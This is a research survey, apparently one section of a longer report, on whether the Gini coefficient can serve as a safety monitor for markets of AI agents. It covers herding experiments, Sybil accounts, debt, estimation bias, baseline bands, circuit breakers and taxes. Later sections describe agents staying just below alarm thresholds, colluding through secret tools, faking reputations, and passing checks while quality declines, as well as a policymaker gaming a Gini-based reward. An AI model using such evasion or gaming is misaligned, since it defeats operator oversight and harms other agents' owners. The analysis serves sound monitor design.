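*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison, although it measures song popularity instead of wealth. It adapts the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict.

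In the new version, language-model agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four to read and decided which of those to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of agents chose independently, eight groups saw how many recommendations each song already had, and another eight saw the same counts with the songs sorted by popularity.

| What agents could see | Average Gini of songs' shares of recommendations |
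|---|---|
| No information about others' choices | 0.446 |
| Recommendation counts | 0.706 |
| Counts, with songs in order of popularity | 0.794 |

The Gini rose with herding. It was higher than in the independent group for all 13 models when the songs were ranked by popularity, and for 12 of the 13 when agents saw only the counts. An operator could not have recognised the increase without the independent group to compare against, because the normal value depended on who was choosing. That value averaged 0.528 for reasoning models and 0.395 for the others, and was 0.187 for the people in the original experiment.

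However, Hashemi and colleagues point out that two groups can have similar Ginis while favouring entirely different songs. They therefore relied mainly on a measure that compares each song's share with its share in the independent group. Listing songs by popularity increased this measure for 12 of the 13 models. The Gini also rose, but the rise was not statistically significant.

Early luck sometimes mattered far more than the songs. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when songs were in order of popularity, their shares among the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with their shares among the other 690. These groups' overall results had a correlation of only 0.118 with the independent choices. The high Gini here mostly meant that agents had copied the first few choices, though in other cases a high Gini could mean that the best songs had won.

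If agents chose sellers by their number of past sales, the Gini of seller revenue could rise, but the increase would not show whether the leading sellers were better than the others or had just found customers first.

### Has anyone compared the Gini with recorded harm?

No published study appears to have tested whether the Gini coefficient of an agent population predicts separately recorded harm. A few studies report both the Gini and harm, but their results are mixed.

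The closest is Rehm's fishery, which reports the Gini alongside starvation and survival. Each row of the table covers 40 runs across eight models.

| Conditions | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with no starvation | Average survivors out of five | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough fish, no laws | 52.5% | 3.1 | 0.079 |
| Enough fish, laws | 75% | 4.0 | 0.045 |
| Too few fish, no laws | 0% | 0.5 | 0.082 |
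| Too few fish, laws | 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.087 |
| Too few fish, laws, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.8 | 0.174 |

When there were enough fish, laws made starvation less common and also came with a lower Gini, as we would hope. But without laws, the Gini was almost the same whether three agents survived on average or fewer than one. And when fish were scarce, letting the agents reason for longer doubled the Gini while making the group much more likely to avoid starvation. All eleven successful runs with extended reasoning involved removing members from the group, which may be why the outcomes were more unequal. (Members that the group removed don't count as starved, so even these successes had victims.)

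This experiment does not test whether the Gini can be used as a warning of harm. Rehm designed it for another purpose, the agents shared a lake instead of trading in a market, and the table compares averages over whole runs instead of comparing early readings with later harm.

A higher Gini did accompany harm in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), where rewards became more unequal when agents used secret tools to collude.

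On the platform that Lei and Lei audited, by contrast, the Gini of the agents' scores barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.577 over about two and a half days. Shortly before, the platform had announced a tenfold reward for certain contributions, but its code typically paid 2.85 times the normal amount, and only under four conditions. Lei and Lei list several innocent explanations for the gap. Nobody could have detected it from the Gini, which is calculated from what agents earned and doesn't include what the platform had promised them.

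Data for a better test may already exist. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days with the same roles and starting conditions but different language models. Some towns developed stable self-government, while in at least one the whole population died. The differences were visible within the first week. The researchers have released their logs, so someone could check whether the Gini of the agents' resources distinguished the failing towns from the stable ones before the deaths began.

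## How reliably can the Gini be measured when the traders are software?

An operator with a complete ledger knows every balance exactly, but the Gini also depends on which accounts are counted as one trader and on what counts as wealth. Both are harder to settle for software than for people, and a mistake in either can distort the Gini far more than ordinary statistical error.

### Accounts are cheap

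If one agent has 91 units of money and nine others have 1 unit each, the Gini is 0.81. If the rich agent spreads its money over 91 accounts, the ledger shows 100 accounts with 1 unit each and the Gini is 0, although one agent still controls 91% of the money.

Extra accounts can also make an equal market look unequal. Ten agents with equal balances have a Gini of 0. If someone opens 90 empty accounts, the Gini rises to 0.9 even though no money has moved. The operator could ignore empty accounts, but would then also miss agents that had gone broke. Anyone could also evade the rule by leaving a tiny sum in each account.

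Splitting a fortune across accounts can raise the measured Gini, so the operator can't treat the reading as a minimum for the true value. In an example from *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025), two agents hold 10 units each, and one splits its money into accounts of 9 and 1. The Gini rises from 0 to 0.3.

Switching to another inequality index doesn't solve the problem. Economists usually want an index to fall when a richer agent gives money to a poorer one and stays at least as rich. Yaish and colleagues prove that no index can meet this requirement and also be immune to Sybil identities. If one agent owns everything, it can hold half its money in each of two accounts, or 90% in one and 10% in the other. An index that meets the economists' requirement must rate the second arrangement as more unequal, but an immune index must give both the same value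 because the same agent owns everything either way. The only immune indices are those that depend only on total wealth, and they can't measure inequality.

The operator therefore needs to know who controls each account, but operators of existing agent platforms often don't know this. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026, but its database listed only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could have registered millions more agents with a simple loop.

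Many extra identities are inactive or harmless. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a set of public blockchain registries where agents record their identities and collect reviews. By May 2026 it had more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service. Bitcoin.org advises people to protect their privacy by using a new address for every payment they receive, so one Bitcoin user can appear to be many.

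### Which unit should the operator count?

Even an operator who knew who controlled what would have to choose whether to calculate the Gini across accounts, running copies of a model, owners or developers. Suppose six accounts hold 10 credits each. Alice owns four, and Bob and Carol own one each. One copy of a model runs three of Alice's accounts, and another copy runs her fourth. Alice's copies come from one developer, and Bob's and Carol's come from another.

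| Unit | Wealth of each unit | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| Running copies of a model | 30, 10, 10, 10 | 0.25 |
| Owners | 40, 10, 10 | 0.33 |
| Developers | 40, 20 | 0.17 |

Owners are usually the best unit for measuring monopoly and exclusion, because they gain control of a market or lose access to it. Developers matter more for shared failures, since one update can change every agent that runs on a developer's model. Running copies are the hardest to count, because a provider can start and stop them at any time and several copies may take turns operating the same account.

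The Gini is a poor measure of dependence on developers, though. If all six accounts ran on one developer's models, the Gini across developers would be 0, which means perfect equality. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) makes the same point about blockchains, where the Gini is also 0 when one remaining participant has all the control.

Counting owners is also difficult. Xiong and colleagues calculated the Gini of agents per wallet as 0.733 on Ethereum, 0.708 on Base and only 0.133 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of the difference seems to reflect how people registered agents. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 48% of the agents, while on BNB Smart Chain batches created just 22 of about 90,000. Some of the largest wallets belong to platforms that register agents for other people, so a wallet with thousands of agents may belong to a service provider rather than a dominant owner.

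The operator also needs to know who owns each account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that creates many identities to vouch for it, and recommends tracing identities to the person or organisation responsible so that a system can disregard endorsements from a common source. An operator could use the same information to combine balances, but there is no settled way to obtain it yet. Flanagan reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and asks what identification would mean for the people the agents act for. Analysts can also guess from accounts' behaviour which ones belong together, but Yaish and colleagues note that such guesses are hard to check without a list of the true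 owners.

### What counts as an agent's wealth?

Cash is the easiest kind of wealth to measure, but if the operator counts only cash, every purchase looks like a loss. Suppose ten agents have 100 credits each, and five of them spend 90 credits on computing time for the following week. The Gini of their cash balances rises from 0 to 0.41. If the operator also counts the computing time at the price the agents paid, the Gini stays at 0.

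The difference can be large for people too. *Monetary Policy and Wealth Inequalities in Great Britain* (2019) found a Gini of about 0.9 for households' net financial wealth and about 0.66 for net housing wealth. Both figures are valid, but a threshold that suits one would be useless for the other.

To include everything an agent owns, the operator needs prices. If one agent has 100 credits and another has 100 hours of computing time, they are equally rich when an hour costs one credit. If the price rises to three credits, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.25, although neither agent has traded. Some quotas also expire or are not for sale, so a market price may overstate what they are worth to the agent that holds them. Once an agent has used its computing time to finish a job, the agent's owner gets the benefit, which does not appear in the agent's accounts.

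Reputation is valuable because it brings in customers, but it is even harder to add to an agent's balance. In the ERC-8004 registries, Xiong and colleagues found that reviewers scored agents on scales that could not be compared, that a single review could move an agent's overall score, and that few reviews came with proof of a real transaction. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers behaved like coordinated fake accounts. On Base, removing their reviews left 87% of the rated agents with no valid review. A Gini calculated from these scores would mostly reflect who had faked them.

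Access to a supplier or a market is binary, so the Gini of access equals the fraction of agents without it. Reporting that fraction directly is simpler.

### Debt can push the Gini above one

If no balance is negative, the Gini can't exceed 1, because the gap between two agents can't be larger than their combined wealth. Debt removes this limit. If one agent has 10 credits and another owes 8, the gap between them is 18 credits, their mean balance is 1 credit, and the Gini is 4.5.

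Cao and Motsch (2022), in *Uncovering a two-phase dynamics from a dollar exchange model*, studied a market where agents with no skill or advantage give each other one dollar at a time and can borrow from a shared bank. The Gini grows roughly with the square root of time while the bank has money to lend, then levels off once the bank is empty. If the agents can together borrow a quarter of their combined net wealth, the long-run distribution they derived implies a Gini of about 1.03.

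The Gini becomes meaningless when debts are about as large as assets. If the indebted agent in the two-agent example borrows and spends another 4 credits, the mean balance falls to −1 and the Gini goes from 4.5 to −5.5. *κ-generalized models of income and wealth distributions* (2016) notes that whenever average net wealth is negative, the Gini is too.

*Study of the Wealth Inequality in the Minority Game* uses a modified Gini for simulated traders that can go into debt. The modified version equals the ordinary Gini when all the balances have the same sign, and approaches 1 when one player in a large population owns everything. An operator who adopted it would have to recalculate any baseline that involves debt, such as the value of 0.9 for Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's market with borrowing, which comes from the ordinary formula.

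### Agents that appear and disappear

People rarely enter or leave a national economy fast enough to change its Gini within a day, but an owner can create a hundred agents in a minute. If ten agents have 100 credits each and ten new ones arrive with 10 credits each, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.41, the same value as when half the agents bought computing time.

Deleting agents can lower the Gini. In a market with balances of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12, the Gini is 0.5. If the owners of the two poorest agents delete them, it drops to 0.37. An owner could also delete a losing agent and replace it with a new one that has a fresh deposit. The Gini would then be calculated from the new agent's balance, which doesn't reflect the owner's loss.

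An operator could avoid this by following the same group of agents from start to finish. But if it leaves out the agents that disappeared, it measures inequality only among those that remain. If it counts their balances as zero, it treats an owner who withdrew a profit the same as one who lost everything. To tell those two owners apart, the operator needs a record of deposits and withdrawals as well as balances.

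### An audit of a live arena

Nearly all these problems came up in October 2026, when Lei and Lei spent nine days auditing AITRAP, their arena of 22 agents. The study measures activity scores, which reflect credits after taxes, refunds and bonuses, rather than the balances of agents that trade with one another.

The Gini of the scores stayed near 0.58 in all three readings, but the Gini of nodes per seat was 0.745. The agents rank quite differently by score than by node count. One seat had 7,782 points from 8 nodes, while another had 178 points from 3,533 nodes. Merging the seats that a public disclosure had linked raised the score Gini to 0.625.

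The share of the top four seats changed far more, from 97.2% on October 19 to 49.4% on October 25, or 56.7% with the merged seats. The rules changed twice in between. The first change replaced a tax on daily earnings that rose to 98% with one that started higher but stopped at 75%. Two days later, the platform raised the rewards for some kinds of contribution and, at the same time, changed how some of its agents chose what to do. The changes came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

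All three Gini readings date from after these changes, so we have no earlier reading to compare them with, but we can calculate a minimum for the earlier value. When the top four of 22 seats hold 97.2% of the total, the Gini is at least 0.972 − 4/22, or 0.79. It equals that minimum if the four hold equal shares and the other 18 hold equal shares. If the same 22 seats were present on October 19, the Gini must have fallen by more than 0.2.

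It is less clear that the agents had become more equal. The top four's share had already fallen to about 50% by October 22. Scores are cumulative, so unless they can also fall, the other seats must have earned more than 30 times as much in those three days as in all the time before. That is possible on a platform a few days old, but a change in how the platform calculated scores could also explain the drop.

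The first author created the platform and introduced both sets of changes, so this was not an independent audit. The paper says that he operates none of the 22 seats, but also that he created several test nodes through one of them. He left those nodes out of the Gini calculations, but the example shows how hard it can be to tell who controls a seat, even when there are only 22.

#### What does the interval mean?

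The 95% interval for the score Gini, 0.41 to 0.72, comes from a bootstrap. The bootstrap draws 22 seats at random from the real 22 with replacement, so some can appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the Gini. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The 22 seats were all the seats on the platform rather than a sample from a larger population, so 0.577 was the Gini of the scores at that moment, with no sampling error for a bootstrap interval to estimate. We could read the interval as a guess about similar arenas that might have existed, but the bootstrap treats the seats as independent, and on AITRAP one agent's reward depends on whether others build on its work.

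An operator would learn more about how luck affects the Gini by running the same market several times. The audit also found two sources of uncertainty unrelated to sampling. Merging seats changed the Gini by about 0.05, and counting nodes instead of points changed it by about 0.16.

### Correcting for small populations

When an operator does have a sample, the usual formula gives a Gini that is too low on average, because it includes each agent's zero gap with itself. The standard correction counts only pairs of different agents, which multiplies the result by N/(N − 1). Vila and Saulo (2025) show in *On the bias of the Gini estimator* that this removes the bias entirely when balances follow a Gamma distribution, such as the exponential distribution that comes from random exchange. The correction would raise the Gini for the 22 AITRAP seats from 0.577 to 0.60.

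The correction is less accurate for other distributions. When balances are small whole numbers, the geometric distribution is the counterpart of the exponential. If agents have one credit on average, the true Gini is then 0.67, but the corrected values from Vila and Saulo's formula average 0.70 for samples of five. *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025) finds that the corrected Gini also tends to be too high when the population combines groups with different Gamma distributions, as a market with several kinds of agents might.

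An operator who wants to know how unequally five particular agents share their money needs no small-sample correction, because those five are the whole population. The operator should use the correction when comparing them with a much larger market or with a theoretical baseline for an infinite population.

### Why do rare fortunes make the Gini look too low?

The N/(N − 1) correction doesn't help much when a few agents are enormously rich. Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017), in *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, drew simulated samples from a Pareto distribution (the kind Jerico and colleagues used) with an exponent β of 1.1. The true Gini of this distribution is 1/(2β − 1), or 0.833. The table gives the average estimate after the correction.

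| Sample size | Average estimated Gini |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 |
| 10,000 | 0.750 |
| 100,000 | 0.775 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.790 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.802 |

In this distribution, the richest one in a million agents hold about 28% of all wealth. A sample of 1,000 agents will almost never include any of them, so most samples miss much of the inequality and give a Gini that is too low. The rare sample that does include one overestimates it greatly.

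Agent markets could have fortunes this extreme. The upper tail is even heavier than in this example when agents permanently differ in how much of their money they hold back from trades, as in Chatterjee, Chakrabarti and Manna's model.

Fontanari and colleagues recommend estimating the Pareto exponent from the data and calculating the Gini from it. With samples of 1,000, this gave the correct Gini of 0.833 on average. But they knew that their simulated data followed a Pareto distribution. An operator would have to assume this, and the estimate could be badly wrong if only the richest few agents' wealth fit that distribution.

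A complete ledger includes the richest agents, but the Gini calculated from it still depends on how many agents there are. If new agents' balances come from the same heavy-tailed distribution as everyone else's, the Gini will typically rise from about 0.71 to 0.75 as a market grows from 1,000 agents to 10,000. An operator might mistake this rise for growing concentration, even though the agents trade as before.

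## How would a monitor that uses the Gini be built?

An operator could simulate its own market with equally skilled agents, record the range of paths the Gini takes, and investigate when the real market's Gini leaves that range. The closest existing proposal is the system of circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper from December 2025. The breakers could trip when one group of agents takes over resources, when agents suddenly trade more often, or when many new tools are created in a short time.

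The response would depend on how serious the problem was. The market could start by raising transaction costs or limiting how fast certain agents can send requests. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone had analysed the anomaly and contained any threat. The paper also recommends tracking who holds computing power and where power is concentrating, but it doesn't name the Gini or any other measure of inequality, or specify how much one group would have to hold to trigger a circuit breaker.

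### Setting up a baseline band

1. Choose what to count, which usually means owners instead of accounts. *Distributional AGI Safety* would make a verified legal owner a condition of entering the market, even for agents that other agents create. Wealth should include anything an agent could sell, valued at fixed prices so that a price change doesn't look like a transfer.

2. Simulate the market with equally skilled agents. The simulation should use the real starting balances, deposits, credit limits and trading partners, with stakes estimated from the trade log. Many runs with different random numbers give a band of paths that luck alone could produce.

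3. Compare the real Gini with the band, not with a fixed level. A reading below the band matters as much as one above it.

4. Rebuild the band whenever the rules or the agents' models change. The new band has to come from a new simulation. If the operator fitted it to recent Gini readings instead, slow exploitation would gradually become part of what counts as normal.

5. Investigate before intervening. A departure from the band shows only that the simulation left something out. This could be fraud, but it could also be a difference in skill or a batch of deposits that the operator forgot to include.

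For example, suppose 100 agents start with equal balances and make yard-sale trades at a stake of 10%. After ten trades each, the Gini should be about 0.16, though most such markets would fall between roughly 0.14 and 0.18 by chance. A reading of 0.22 would be worth investigating, although it is far below Lei and Lei's threshold of 0.7. If the stake were 20%, the Gini should be nearly 0.3, and 0.22 would be suspiciously low.

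### How much could the band detect?

*JaxMARL-BC* (Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues, 2026) shows how clearly a band can separate equal agents from unequal ones. It simulates 200 households that learn how much to save but don't trade in pairs. When the households differed only in luck, such as whether they had a job, the Gini of their capital averaged 0.20 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the researchers gave some households much higher returns than others, the average rose to 0.72.

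A band of two standard deviations around the first result would run from 0.10 to 0.30, so a monitor would easily detect the change. But some households had earned more from the same amount of capital, and none had cheated.

Ten runs are too few to set an alarm that rarely goes off by mistake. If a band contains 95% of the simulated readings at each moment, an honest market will spend 5% of its time outside it, or 72 minutes a day. The operator could widen the band until only one simulated market in 100 leaves it during a month of trading. Estimating how often such a rare event happens takes hundreds or thousands of runs. This may be practical, since Montagnani and colleagues completed 110 runs in about two hours.

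Even a well-made band can miss exploitation. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the advantage of the stronger model would have produced a Gini of about 0.035 on its own. Independent causes of inequality don't simply add up, though. If luck already produces a Gini of 0.16, the two together give roughly

$$\sqrt{0.16^2 + 0.035^2} \approx 0.164$$

which is well inside the band for 100 agents. The market would need several thousand agents before luck averaged out enough to reveal the difference. Anthropic found it with only 69 people, by comparing what the two models paid and charged for the same items.

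An advantage that agents can reinvest would be easier to detect. At first, it widens the gap between agents in proportion to the number of trades, while luck spreads their balances only in proportion to the square root of that number.

### Which other measures would help?

An operator can't tell from an unexpected Gini alone what has gone wrong, but other measures can narrow down the cause. The table shows some of these measures for the three economies of 100 agents that all have a Gini of about 0.5.

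| Measure | Equal agents trade at random | Half the agents have nothing | One agent has 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the richest 1% | about 5% | 2% | 51% |
| Agents with nothing | few or none | 50 | none |
| Random meetings where an agent can't pay | few or none | 75% | none |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | about 200 | 200 | about 2,600 |

(With 100 agents, the richest 1% is a single agent. In a very large market with random exchange, the richest 1% would hold 5.6%.)

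The top share reveals the dominant agent. The number of agents with nothing and the number of attempted trades that fail both reveal exclusion, but the total volume of trade does not.

Competition regulators use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of participants' percentage shares. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of a market, which score 2,600. American regulators generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. The economy with one dominant agent scores far above 1,800. The other two both score about 200, so the index can't distinguish harmless random exchange from a market that excludes half its members.

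These thresholds don't suit agents' balances well, because regulators apply them to firms' shares of a particular market, not to savings. Five agents with equal balances would score 2,000, which counts as highly concentrated, although their Gini is 0. Börgers and Greengard's proof also implies that fair trades raise the index on average, so a yard-sale market in which every pair keeps meeting would eventually pass 1,800 without any misconduct. The index therefore needs its own baseline band.

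The Herfindahl-Hirschman index makes it easy to calculate the effect of a hidden link between accounts. If two traders with shares of a% and b% turn out to have the same owner, the index rises by 2ab, so two traders with 10% each would add 200 points. In merger review, an increase of more than 100 points is significant in an already highly concentrated market.

None of the measures in the table shows whether poor agents can become rich. To find out, the operator needs to measure each agent's wealth on at least two dates and calculate the correlation between the earlier and later wealth ranks. But this correlation can miss a permanent monopoly. If the agent with 51% of the wealth stays on top while the other 99 change places at random, the correlation is only about 0.03, close to the zero expected if all 100 changed places at random. The operator should therefore record how long the same agent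 has been the richest as well.

### Who holds the money?

The Gini ignores which agents are rich. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a measure that takes this into account. In this proposed market, an agent's budget limit depends on its lowest score across three kinds of test. They check whether it obeys constraints when its instructions are compressed, whether it rejects made-up information, and whether its ethical reasoning affects its decisions. The safety of the whole market is the average of these lowest scores, weighted by exposure:

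$$S = \frac{\sum_i E_i R_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

Rᵢ is agent i's lowest score, from 0 to 1, which declines with the time since its last test. Eᵢ is the agent's exposure, the total penalties attached to its current contracts.

If the five agents with 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 credits each have exposure equal to their balance, S is 0.74 when the richest agent scores 0.9 and the others score 0.5. If one of the poorest agents is the one that scores 0.9 instead, S is 0.52. The Gini is 0.5 in both cases.

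S does not measure concentration, however. If every agent scores 0.9, S is 0.9 whether they all have equal exposure or one agent has nearly all of it. An operator would need both S and a measure of inequality. The tests would also have to predict how agents behave in a real market. Baxi has not yet tried S in a simulation or a pilot.

S can fall as the market grows, although Baxi also argues that it can't. The proof shows that a new agent's contribution to S is never negative, but S is an average, so a new agent can still lower it. If an agent with an exposure of 4 and a score of 0.5 joins the market where S is 0.74, S drops to 0.70. This makes S more useful as a monitor, because a measure that could never fall could not reveal a decline.

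### Taxes on wealth and on trades

An operator who investigates and decides that wealth is too concentrated could redistribute it through a tax. Dias and Gonçalves compared two taxes in a yard-sale market of 10,000 agents, each with its own fixed stake. After every round of trades, the simulation collected the tax and shared it equally among the poorest agents.

An 11% tax on wealth brought the Gini below 0.25 when the poorest quarter of agents shared the proceeds, but an 11% tax on the amounts traded left it close to its maximum, no matter how many agents shared the money. The tax on trades had to reach about a third before the Gini fell to 0.5. At that rate, with the best choice of recipients for each tax, the Gini was still about 4.5 times as high as with a tax on wealth.

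An 11% tax on all wealth raises far more than an 11% tax on the money that changes hands. A more serious weakness of the tax on trades is that trade in a yard-sale market shrinks as wealth concentrates, so the tax raises the least money when redistribution is most needed.

Combining taxes on trades and wealth worked best at high rates. With a total rate of 44%, the Gini reached its lowest value, about 0.10, when between a third and a half of that rate fell on trades. At 16%, a tax on wealth alone did best, with a Gini of 0.14. In both cases, reaching the minimum required distributing the proceeds among more than half of all agents.

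An operator that pays the poorest accounts also gives owners a reason to open empty ones.

### Floors and ceilings

*Wealth exchange under ceiling and flooring constraints* (Cao, Motsch and Garcia Umbarita, 2026) tests a wealth floor and ceiling in a model where agents give each other one dollar at a time, as in Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's simplest rule. An agent at or below the floor can receive money but can't give any, and an agent at or above the ceiling can give but not receive.

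With a floor but no ceiling, Cao and colleagues proved that the long-run Gini falls as the floor rises. If μ is the average balance and m is the gap between the average and the floor, their formula simplifies to

$$G = \frac{m(1+m)}{\mu(1+2m)}$$

The fraction of agents at the floor is 1/(m + 1). The table gives both values when the average balance is 5 dollars.

| Floor | Gini | Agents that can't pay |
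|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 50% |

A floor of 4 dollars protects agents' savings, which lowers the Gini and makes this market look very equal. But the floor also makes exclusion worse, because at any moment half the agents can't buy anything until someone pays them. A top-up from the operator would avoid this problem, but someone would have to pay for it.

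Ceilings also lower the Gini. With an average balance of 5 dollars, no floor and a ceiling of 10, balances end up evenly spread from 0 to 10, which gives a Gini of 0.36, compared with 0.55 without the ceiling. Numerical results suggest that a lower ceiling produces a lower Gini at every stage, though Cao and colleagues have not proved this. A rich owner could get round a ceiling by opening another account.

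### Do circuit breakers reduce harm?

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated small markets of scripted agents, some honest and others opportunistic, deceptive or hostile. The software estimated the probability that each interaction was harmful. A circuit breaker froze any agent whose running average of these estimates exceeded a threshold, so it responded to estimated harm, not inequality.

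The table shows the threshold's effect on one market of seven agents, averaged over five runs. Harm is the average estimated probability that an accepted interaction was harmful, and welfare measures the agents' total gains.

| Threshold for a freeze | Harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.5% | 38 |
| 35% | 30.0% | 109 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 144 |
| 65% | 32.7% | 147 |
| 80% | 32.7% | 147 |

The strictest setting destroyed most of the welfare without making the market safer. A typical interaction had about a 30% chance of being harmful, so a threshold of 20% probably froze honest agents as well as harmful ones. A threshold of 35% led to the least harm, but welfare was about a quarter lower than under the loosest settings.

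Taxing transactions did not help either. As the tax rose from zero to 30%, welfare fell from 136 to 72 and harm rose slightly, from 29.4% to 31.3%. The payoff formulas subtract the tax without returning it to any agent, so part of the lost welfare is the tax. Dias and Gonçalves's taxes could reduce inequality because the proceeds went back to poorer agents.

In another market, Aiersilan and Savitt charged agents for the harm they were expected to cause. Welfare fell from 262 to −68 as the charge rose to the full cost of the harm, but harm stayed at 31.5% because the scripted agents couldn't change their behaviour. In a related experiment, they combined the charge with an adaptive threshold for accepting interactions, and harm fell by 34%. An operator should therefore test a charge on agents that can respond to it.

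Aiersilan and Savitt's headline result, that strict governance cut welfare by 40% without improving safety, is weaker evidence than the results in the table, where only the threshold changed. The headline result compares a strictly governed market of seven agents, including a hostile one, with an ungoverned market of five agents, none of them hostile, and the two markets also had different payoffs.

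### What happens when the Gini becomes a target?

Agents that know where an alarm is set can stay just below it. Aiersilan and Savitt included three such agents in a market of eight agents. Harm averaged 35.3%, and none of the runs met the researchers' success criteria. Yet this market had the highest welfare of the seven markets they compared, so an operator looking only at total gains would have thought it was doing well.

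*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends changing the conditions that trigger an intervention and hiding them from the agents, much as financial auditors don't reveal exactly what they will check. A baseline band would be hard to hide, because any agent that knows the market's rules could run the same simulations. Secrecy also makes it harder for an owner to challenge a mistaken freeze.

A rich agent could exploit others without changing the Gini. Suppose five agents hold 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 credits. The richest overcharges the agent with 2 credits by half a credit, then gives a third of a credit to one of the poorest. The Gini stays at exactly 0.5, and the richest agent has gained a sixth of a credit. If it secretly controls the poor agent's account, it has gained the full half credit.

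More detailed measures make this kind of evasion harder. In a related case study by Aiersilan and Savitt, an agent cut its costs by 98% while the quality of its work declined, and it still passed every pass-or-fail check. Measures that tracked the estimated quality of each interaction detected the decline. But the agent wasn't trying to game those measures, so we don't know how well they would work if an agent were optimizing for them.

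The risk is greater if a system's reward depends directly on the Gini. Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist, published in 2022, used reinforcement learning to find tax policies for a simulated economy. It rewarded the policymaker for equality multiplied by productivity:

$$W = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right)\sum_i x_i$$

where xᵢ is what agent i has. This has a simple interpretation. If we pick two different agents at random and note what the poorer one has, W is the average of that amount multiplied by the number of agents. A policy can therefore score well by helping poor agents, but it gets the same score if it doubles total wealth while halving the equality term.

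If agents can leave the market, a policymaker can also raise W by driving out the poorest agents. The five agents in the example above have a W of 7.5. Without the two poorest, W rises to 8, even though the market has lost two members and two credits. The AI Economist had a fixed population, so its policymaker could not do this, but agents can leave a commercial market at any time.

Later work has made such simulations faster and more varied. According to Montagnani and colleagues, a version called EconoJax trains 100 agents in fifteen minutes instead of several days. The *LLM Economist* (2025) studies taxation in a population of language-model agents. Montagnani and colleagues' simulator can handle 200,000 households, which try to improve their own lives. The researchers use the resulting Gini only to check how closely the simulation resembles a real economy, so it is not part of any agent's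 reward.
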